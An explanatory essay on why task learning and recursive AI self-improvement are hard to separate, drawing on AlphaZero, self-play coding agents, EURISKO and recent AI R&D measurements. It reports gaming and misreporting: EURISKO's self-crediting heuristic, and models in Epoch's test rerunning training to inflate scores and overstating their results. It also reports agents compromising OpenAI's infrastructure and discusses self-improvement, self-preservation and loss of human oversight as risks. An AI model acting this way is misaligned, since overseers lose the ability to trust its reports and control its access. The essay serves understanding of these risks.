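# Why task-specific learning and open-ended self-improvement are hard to tell apart in general-purpose AI

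## Learning, tasks and self-improvement defined

A chess program can train itself to play better chess, and a language model can train itself to write better code. Both are ordinary machine learning, in which a system practises a task, receives scores for its attempts, and learns to score higher. Getting better at chess does not enable a program to write any of the code that trains it. But AI systems are software, so a language model that gets better at writing and repairing software also gets better at a large part of the work of building language models. This makes it unclear whether the model is learning its task or starting to improve itself, a question that did not arise with chess programs. Much of the thinking about AI safety assumes that this question has an answer.

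The best-known chess program of this kind is AlphaZero, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of the game and no other chess knowledge. A neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program plays games against itself, using a search procedure that relies on both outputs to choose moves. Each game ends with a score under the rules (a loss is −1, a draw 0, a win +1), and training adjusts the network so that its estimates move toward the actual results and its move probabilities toward the moves the search favoured. The adjusted network then plays the next games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess engine, and the finished version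 lost none of its 100 match games against it. The same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the researchers trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, so the copy that played Go used nothing the chess copy had learned.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites AlphaZero as an inspiration and applies a similar method to software. One language model plays two roles. The injector explores a real codebase, introduces a bug, and selects existing tests that expose it. The solver then has to repair the code until those tests pass. If $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the injector's reward is $1 - 1.8s$ for a bug that the solver fixes some of the time, −0.8 for one that it always or never fixes, and −1 for one that fails the automatic validity checks. The injector is therefore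 rewarded most for bugs that are hard but possible to fix, and which bugs are hard changes as the solver improves. Training added 10.4 points to the model's score on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe real software problems in ordinary English, which the self-play training never did. *SWE-growth* (2026) also uses an injector and a solver, but trains them separately from the same base model and has a frozen third model attempt the same repairs for comparison.

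Wei and colleagues designed their method to work on arbitrary codebases. The code that trains language models is a codebase.

### What "task-specific" leaves open

A standard definition of machine learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997). A program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its score on those tasks, as measured by P, rises with more E. In his example, T is playing checkers, P is the share of games won, and E is practice games the program plays against itself. The same description fits AlphaZero, with chess in place of checkers.

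Under Mitchell's definition, a program learns relative to some task class T, so every learner is "task-specific" in some sense, and the term is uninformative until someone specifies T. People usually mean something stronger by it, that a program gets better with experience at a task class someone fixed in advance. This is easy to check for chess, because anyone can tell whether a program is playing chess. For a language model, T might be "repair bugs in Python", "write software", or "do whatever the user asks", and Mitchell's definition allows all three.

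Mitchell's definition also covers more unusual tasks. If T includes learning a new task from a few examples, the definition covers learning to learn. If T includes building AI systems and P measures the quality of those systems, it covers self-improvement too, as long as the program's own successors are among the systems it builds. So the definition cannot by itself separate task-specific learning from self-improvement, because the distinction depends on which tasks someone chooses to include in T.

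An example shows how that choice affects what counts as plain learning. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) imagine a biologist who has measured three specimens of a new insect species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next. A neural network can read the measurements in order and output a prediction. Researchers train it on measurements from a great many species, until it predicts well after seeing only a few specimens of a species that wasn't in its training data. This is meta-learning, which Binz and colleagues define, following Schaul and Schmidhuber, as using experience to change a learner so that it becomes better at learning from further experience. Described that way, the training sounds like the beginnings of self-improvement, but if T is "predict lengths for any insect species after a few measurements", the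 whole training run is plain learning in Mitchell's sense. The network and the data are the same under both descriptions. Binz and colleagues grant that telling meta-learning from normal learning is often "not so trivial", and they attribute part of the confusion to researchers not specifying what they are studying.

Learning to learn can also be limited in scope. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) treats tasks as draws from an "environment", a fixed source of related problems. Its main theorem bounds how many tasks, and how many examples of each, a learner must see before a family of solutions that works on all of them will very probably also contain good solutions to new tasks. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. Such a learner gets better at learning but is still task-specific, provided that somebody fixed the environment beforehand.

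### The parts of an agent

A present-day AI agent has several parts that change in different ways, so anyone who says it has improved itself has to say which part changed.

A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, is one that people can use for tasks nobody specifically built it for. Its *weights* are the numbers inside the neural network, which training sets and developers usually freeze at release. Its *context* is the input it has at a given moment, including the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. A model can adapt to examples in its context without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Once trained, the insect network learns a new species this way from the measurements in its input, and it loses what it learned when that input is removed.

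*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word *harness* for everything that turns a bare model into an agent, including prompts, tools, control code and memory. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing and acting until some condition stops it. The harness is ordinary text and software, so both people and the agent can read and edit it. *External memory* is a store outside the weights that the model can read and write, such as a file of notes or a database. The survey counts it as part of the harness, but it deserves its own name because it lets an agent change lastingly while its weights stay fixed.

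Two more terms describe how any of these parts gets better. The *improver* is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. The *evaluator* is whatever scores a candidate change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good an output is. In AlphaZero, the improver is mostly a training algorithm that DeepMind's researchers wrote, the evaluator is the rules of chess, and the network cannot rewrite either one. In Wei and colleagues' system, the model supplies part of its own evaluator, since it chooses which of the codebase's tests its repairs must pass and writes the scripts that run them and read the results. The researchers control the rest. Fixed scripts check that each bug is real, and the system restores the original test files before scoring a repair so that the solver cannot pass by tampering with them.

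Coding agents that edit their own source code do part of the improver's job themselves. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), an agent proposes changes to its own code, the new version is scored on coding benchmarks, and an archive keeps the versions that still run and can still edit a codebase. The process that maintains the archive and picks which version to modify next is outside the code the agent may edit, so people can still redesign the improver. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for instance, changes the evidence behind each edit. Earlier agents of this type typically revised themselves after looking at one failure on one task. The newer method also compares an agent's attempts across several tasks, or compares its attempt with another agent's at the same task, to help distinguish a defect in the agent from a peculiarity of the task.

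### Self-improvement and the fear of it

*Self-improvement* happens when a system helps produce a better version of itself, where some evaluator defines "better". Chen and colleagues also count a system improving its outputs, as when a model revises its own draft. The narrower sense is more useful for safety, because revising a draft doesn't change the system that wrote it.

Even the narrow sense covers many systems, because "taking part" comes in degrees. AlphaZero takes part in its own improvement by playing the games it trains on, and Wei and colleagues describe it as a self-improving system. People who worry about self-improvement are presumably not worried about this kind.

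*Recursive self-improvement* adds the condition that the new version must also be better at producing further improvements. This is closer to the worry, but it does not cleanly exclude chess. A stronger AlphaZero plays stronger games, which become the training data for the next round, so there is a loop of sorts. However, the stronger network does not help improve the training algorithm, and the loop cannot go beyond perfect play. With a coding agent, the loop can include the system that makes the improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* treats rising scores on coding benchmarks as evidence that its agent is also getting better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. That inference is reasonable, but an agent could get better at fixing bugs in other people's software without getting better at modifying itself.

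Some writers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the most autonomous systems. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In mid-2026 the company judged that it had not reached that point. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, but people still chose the research directions. This falls short of Anthropic's definition, but may already count as a degree of recursive self-improvement under the broader definition, depending on whether each Claude model makes the next one better at AI development. Researchers have proposed formal levels to classify such cases.

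People fear that self-improving AI could advance too fast for them to oversee. If each improvement makes the next one quicker, the pace of progress depends less and less on people, while the checks on it (reading the code, testing the model, deciding whether to release it) still run at the pace people can manage. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a process could end in an "intelligence explosion". A milder version of the mismatch is visible now, as Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its models write more code. The company also warns that the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Many people would say that a system should be allowed to get as good as it can at medicine, accounting or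 software, but forbidden to improve itself without limit. Such a rule would keep most of the benefits of learning and close off this route to catastrophe, if people could tell the two kinds of learning apart. Anthropic's proposal, which doesn't depend on that distinction, is to give the world the option of slowing or pausing frontier development altogether, with ways to verify that every leading developer has complied.

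### Open-endedness

People often use "open-ended" to describe the kind of improvement they would forbid. In the ordinary sense, a process is open-ended if nobody fixed its task class or its stopping point in advance. The term also has a technical sense, and a process can be open-ended in one sense but not the other.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, which might be game strategies, designs or scientific papers, and the observer tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,n)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $n$ after seeing the first $t$. The series is novel if, however much the observer has already seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

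$$\forall t,\ \forall n>t,\ \exists n'>n:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,n')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,n)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall n,\ \forall t<t'<n:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',n)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,n)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. A television showing static is not open-ended, because its output stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

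Applied to real systems, the definition gives results that may surprise readers who have the ordinary sense of "open-ended" in mind. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, counts as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that they did not expect but could learn from, even though it only played Go. A language model trained on a fixed body of data can do a very wide range of tasks, but it does not count as open-ended, at least for an observer able to model that data. Hughes and colleagues allow that regular retraining or clever use of the context could change this. A system can therefore be both task-specific and open-ended in the technical sense, as AlphaGo was, and a ban on open-ended systems would have covered AlphaGo but not a general-purpose model trained on fixed data.

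Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows perfect play and judges AlphaZero's strategies by how often they would beat its own. Nothing AlphaZero does would be novel to the oracle, so for the oracle AlphaZero is not open-ended. For an average club player, AlphaZero stops being open-ended when its style becomes too strange to learn from. The judgment can change with the length of observation too, since AdA, an agent that trains on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, keeps producing new abilities for about a month of training and then levels off.

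A research definition of open-endedness can depend on the observer, since anyone who names an observer can then measure it, but this dependence is awkward for a safety rule. If people can no longer follow a system's work, the system is no longer learnable to them and so no longer counts as open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues point this out and add that such a system may well be unsafe. A regulator who relied on the technical definition would stop classifying the system as open-ended at about the time the classification was most needed.

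The plain sense works better here because it classifies AlphaZero as most people would, as a system whose task class was chess throughout, regardless of who was observing it. But this sense requires someone to have fixed a task class beforehand, and a general-purpose model has no such predefined class.

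## Why a general system's tasks include improving AI

If nobody limits the tasks a system may learn, those tasks include building AI systems. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion rests on the same point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

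Good's machine already outclasses everyone at everything. A version of the argument for present-day models can start from less:

1. A general-purpose system can take on any intellectual task.
2. Designing AI systems is an intellectual task.
3. A learning system gets better with experience at the tasks it takes on.

A general-purpose system that works on AI design will get better at designing AI systems, including its own successors, which is self-improvement even though the system is only learning a task.

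This conclusion is weaker than Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion also requires each gain in design ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and Good does not argue for that step. But even the weaker conclusion makes it hard to permit learning while forbidding self-improvement, because the learning includes self-improvement.

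### EURISKO, a program that worked on its own rules

By the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built a small working example, a program called EURISKO. It explored a subject using heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if a concept has proved useful, try a more specialised version of it". Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it led to something valuable. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as the things it reasoned about, so one heuristic could alter another and test whether the new version did better. The program's subject areas included elementary mathematics, chip design, fleets for a space-war game called Traveller, and its own heuristics.

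The fleets won a national Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and the program 40%. Work on the heuristics produced one that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it checked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

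EURISKO could work on improving itself, but this never led to runaway self-improvement, so a program can have self-improvement among its tasks without that result. Lenat came to think that EURISKO lacked common-sense knowledge, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand. EURISKO also shows that the two kinds of learning may differ little inside a system, since the same procedure improved the fleets and the heuristics. An observer could tell which it was improving only because Lenat had labelled the subject areas.

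### Whether there is a general ability to improve

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that no system is general and that all intelligence is specialised for a particular body, environment and set of problems. He gave the example of a human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, which would probably not survive for long. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

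Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, replied that the theorem has little bearing on the real world. Nearly all possible problems contain no pattern to learn, but real ones are full of patterns, and a learner that exploits them can succeed at tasks nobody prepared it for. Human brains evolved without any need for rocketry, yet people reached the Moon. The argument also requires less generality than Chollet assumes. Its conclusion still follows if "any intellectual task" is narrowed to "the tasks that make up AI research". A system that could write software, do mathematics and run experiments could do that research even if it couldn't control an octopus's body.

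The economist Robin Hanson doubted that intelligence is one general thing that can be improved. In his 2011 parody, *The Betterness Explosion*, someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at devising theories of betterness, and soon he is making everything around him better. The story is silly because health, wealth and good organisation improve for separate reasons. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" likewise covers many mental abilities that each depend on their own tricks.

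Language models have weakened this objection, because larger networks and more data raised scores in many fields at once. But it remains a plausible description of how AI research proceeds. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, and *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats it as a record of improvements. One human contribution, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Four recent entries credit help from AI systems. If AI progress mostly consists of many separate improvements like these, it may well be slower than Good expected, but each improvement will also look like an ordinary engineering task, which makes self-improvement harder to identify.

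### Drexler's services and the case for agents

Designing AI consists of many tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* asks readers to accept the common assumption that much of this work is software engineering. If so, a model that learns to write software has already learned much of AI research, whether or not anyone intended it to.

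In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could automate its own development without a self-improving agent. He described AI development as a set of services, each of which completes a bounded task with bounded resources. One service might propose network designs while others prepare data, run training or test the product. Better products are then used to build better services, so the technology improves recursively even though no component works on itself or has any goal beyond its current task.

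The system Drexler describes is reassuring if the danger comes from a single agent with its own ambitions, but it makes learning harder to distinguish from self-improvement. Every service in it is task-specific by the strictest standard, yet together the services improve the system. An inspector could examine each service, find only permitted learning, and miss the improvement loop that runs through all of them.

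PostTrainBench, a test described in Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), measures something close to one of Drexler's services. An agent receives a language model that someone else built and has to train it to do better on a given benchmark, while the agent's own weights stay the same. Scores rose from 9.9% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for its Opus 4.6 within about six months.

The writer Gwern Branwen thought people would not be content with services like these. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) contrasts tools, which compute answers for people to act on, with agents, which act themselves. Agents are worth more commercially because they don't have to wait for a person at every step. Gwern added that they should also become more intelligent, because a system that is good at making decisions can decide what data to learn from, which computations to run and which network design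 to try. Competition would then push developers from tools toward agents that manage their own learning.

AI companies now do some of what each writer described. They divide research into bounded jobs, as Drexler expected, and give many of those jobs to copies of one general-purpose model, which his scheme did not require. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

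### Self-improvement as a step in another task

In the cases so far, someone asked the system to work on AI. A second argument does not depend on such a request. Stephen Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a chess-playing robot and claimed that even this could be dangerous without careful design. A system that can act on the world to pursue a goal can also act on itself, since it is part of the world. A change to its own software lasts, so it can improve every later decision. A sufficiently capable chess robot would therefore have a reason to improve itself in order to play better chess.

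Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some instrumental goals, which are pursued as a means to something else, are useful for almost any final goal. He counted cognitive enhancement among them, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources. On this argument, a system can pursue self-improvement as a means to completing an assigned task, even if AI research isn't one of its assigned tasks.

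The argument is conditional. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, allow that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system in this way, but say that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. The same caution applies to self-improvement. An agent with an hour to fix a bug will usually do best by fixing the bug. Improving itself first makes sense only if the task is long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort and the agent can reach some part of itself that is worth changing. AlphaZero met neither condition, since it had no representation of its own code and could only make chess moves. A coding agent on a week-long project comes closer because it can write itself new tools and notes.

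There is evidence that agents take consequential steps nobody assigned. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. This is weak evidence that agents would pursue self-improvement, because breaking into infrastructure is a different act, but it is a reason not to rely on the assigned task to limit what an agent will do.

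### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what, precisely, the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The answer affects whether the argument's conclusion deserves the name at all.

In the narrowest sense of self-improvement, the "self" is one running system. Yudkowsky described this in 2008 as an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Some writers now call this introspective self-improvement. They use "extrospective" for AI that builds a different model the way human researchers would, by reading papers, writing code and running experiments. Extrospective work is easier to oversee because it leaves code, logs and training runs that people can inspect, whereas an introspective system could watch and alter its own thinking with little outward trace. Current models have no special insight into their own weights, so nearly all the self-improvement that companies report is extrospective. Progress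 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could change this by giving models a way to read and edit themselves.

The "self" in self-improvement could instead mean a line of successors. People usually mean this when they say that Claude is helping to build the next Claude, but the connection between the two is partly a matter of branding. If an Anthropic model trains another company's model, as in PostTrainBench, it is not improving itself or its successor, though it uses skills that would work equally well on the next Claude. A ban on self-improvement in this sense would depend on whose model the agent was training, which is a poor guide to what the agent can do. The instrumental argument is also somewhat weaker here, because an agent with a goal benefits from a more capable successor only if the successor shares that goal.

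The broadest candidate for a self-improving system is a company's whole research process, including its people, computers and AI. This process does improve itself, but it did so before AI was of any help. Chollet pointed out that science also improves itself, by producing tools that make better science possible, and argued that it has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite enormous growth in the resources devoted to it.

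AI companies disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, while some other companies, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), apply the term whenever AI helps improve AI models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

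Salvaggio worries that a closed loop would degrade, because copies of one model working on automatically graded tasks lack diversity and their choices converge. This is a reasonable objection to a system left entirely to itself, but it applies less to the companies' current arrangements, since at OpenAI people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### How well models do AI research

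A learner gets better at what it practises almost by definition, but whether a model can practise AI research needs evidence, and depends on feedback. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong and training makes the successful kinds of text more likely. Parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, since a program runs or crashes, and a training method reaches a given score sooner or later than its rival. But no automatic check can determine whether a question deserves six months of a researcher's work, and Salvaggio doubts that gains on checkable tasks also improve the other abilities.

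The largest body of data on everyday research work comes from OpenAI. Its September report announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI followed it in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the rise may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

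Success rates vary widely around the averages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Both are technical work in the same company, so "AI research" is too broad to treat as a single skill, much as Hanson would have predicted.

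Agents still play a small part in deciding what to do. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output in OpenAI's September data, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI considers humans "still central to AI development".

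Models have done worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it, and neither had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Sol seems to have achieved its gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

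Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Lenat's self-crediting heuristic exploited its evaluator in a similar way. This is a serious defect in a system meant to improve AI, because a loop that selects inflated results may run many times without improving anything.

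Newer models whose training data probably included the paper scored higher, but even the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Part of the difficulty is therefore making an idea work, so a shortage of new ideas cannot fully explain the models' results.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set the broadest task. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, and had them attempt the whole project, from designing the study to interpreting the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the work and rejected both results. According to Salvaggio's summary, the agents used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had become obviously fruitless. Two projects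 are a very small sample, but the failures fit what OpenAI's researchers said about judgment.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, and Epoch tested models that had successors by October, whereas OpenAI's highest success rates are for October. The tasks also differ in how much they leave the model to decide. Models do best on well-defined, assigned tasks and worst when they must recognise for themselves that an approach has failed.

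However, this evidence does not show a single system getting better at AI research through its own practice, which is what the premise about learning describes. OpenAI's success rates doubled because the company released better models and its staff learned to use them, not because one model learned from seven months of doing research. The evidence does show that developers can train research ability into models, generation by generation, which is enough for improvement through successors.

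Such help does not necessarily speed up AI development as a whole, since faster coding is of little use if researchers are waiting for something else. The evaluation organisation METR investigated this at Anthropic over eleven weeks, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Taken literally, these figures mean that the added assistance accounts for a little under two fifths of the present pace, and whatever drove progress before accounts for most of the rest.

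The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The index also covers mostly well-defined tasks, which models learn most easily. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use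 of Anthropic's models for the work.

Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. OpenAI is more cautious and expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the new constraint. Kirgis and colleagues' commentary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, adds limits on computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. It may also get harder to predict which of them is right, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant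 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

Much of the help that agents give AI researchers is mundane. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding sessions and worked on improving other systems instead. Finding out why a job failed on a computer cluster is routine software work, so a model that learns to do it for customers can also do it for an AI laboratory.

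## How learning one task changes performance on others

Skill at troubleshooting carries over easily because the work is much the same everywhere. A second argument against the line between learning and self-improvement is that practice at one task may change a general system's performance at any other task, even one that looks nothing like it, because the system can bring anything it knows to a new problem. If so, restricting practice to a class of tasks fixed in advance does not restrict the system's improvement to that class.

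### Isotropic thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor worked out the underlying idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He distinguished input systems, such as vision, from the central systems that decide what to believe. An input system uses a small stock of information and ignores everything else a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and the lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Central systems have no such limit, and Fodor called them *isotropic*, meaning that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. His model was science, where botany could in principle settle a question in astronomy if someone saw how to connect the two.

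His example of isotropy was analogy. Physicists used what they knew about flowing water to think about electric current, and what they knew about the solar system to think about the atom. Nobody could have listed these analogies beforehand, because each connected subjects that people had assumed were unrelated. A rule that let someone study hydraulics without getting better at electricity would have been unworkable.

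AlphaZero, with its separate network for each game, is more like one of Fodor's input systems. A language model keeps what it has learned in one set of weights, so training it on one task can change weights that other tasks also use. (An agent can also carry a lesson between tasks in written notes, with its weights unchanged.)

However, isotropy is a claim about what *may* be relevant, and a thinker can hold two useful facts without connecting them. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once, then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions, but most people did not use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help. So Fodor's argument implies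 that a lesson isn't guaranteed to affect only the task that taught it, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular lesson affects other tasks.

### Which tasks count as different

Experimenters who want to measure *transfer*, a change in performance on one task caused by learning another, must first decide which tasks count as different. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the tasks themselves don't determine this. In his example, which pieces of airport luggage are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. An onlooker might group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about ownership and destination.

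We can say that some things are more alike than others only after deciding which properties matter. If any set of things counts as a property, then in a world of $n$ things every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, so counting shared properties can't show which pairs are more alike.

Repairing a payroll program and repairing a program that trains language models take almost the same work from a programmer, but their consequences, which a regulator will care about, differ greatly. What a network learns from one task and applies to the other depends on features that nobody chose, and these may not match how either the programmer or the regulator would classify the tasks.

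### From games and code to mathematics

Some of the clearest evidence of transfer comes from games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The rules determine the winner, and training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. Moving first can be an advantage, so the system keeps a running average $b$ of the results for each side of each game. It learns from $R - b$, the result minus that average, so a player gets little credit for winning on a side that usually wins. Without this correction, the models soon stopped reasoning before they moved.

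After training on the games, which contained no school mathematics or science, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved its average score from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning in the games and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, splitting a problem into cases appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values transferred less well, appearing in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions. Models that had already received more training gained far less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a Qwen model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 improved by 1.4. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on the same training loop to try to make more of the reasoning transfer.

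In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on arcade-style games. In Snake, the model steers toward apples and avoids collisions, and in a puzzle called Rotation, it judges how far an object has turned. The researchers tested several versions of the Snake training on mathematics, geometry, and CLEVR+, a set of arithmetic and counting problems about pictures of blocks.

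| Test (% correct) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | The same, without reasoning hints | The same, with random labels | Imitation of example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.7 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 38.0 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| CLEVR+ | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 55.4 | 71.5 |

The gains are very uneven and depend partly on hints in the game's instructions, such as a suggestion to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without the hints, the gain in mathematics shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.3, so some of the apparent transfer from Snake came from mathematics that the researchers had put in the instructions. The large gain on CLEVR+ mostly remains, but it isn't specific to games, since a model that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems scored 79.3% on CLEVR+.

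Programming also seems to carry over to mathematics. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both set and solve puzzles about short programs. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system checked answers by running the code. Much like the bug injector in Wei and colleagues' system, the model got the most reward for setting puzzles that it could solve only occasionally. After this training, the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 15.2 for its coding variant.

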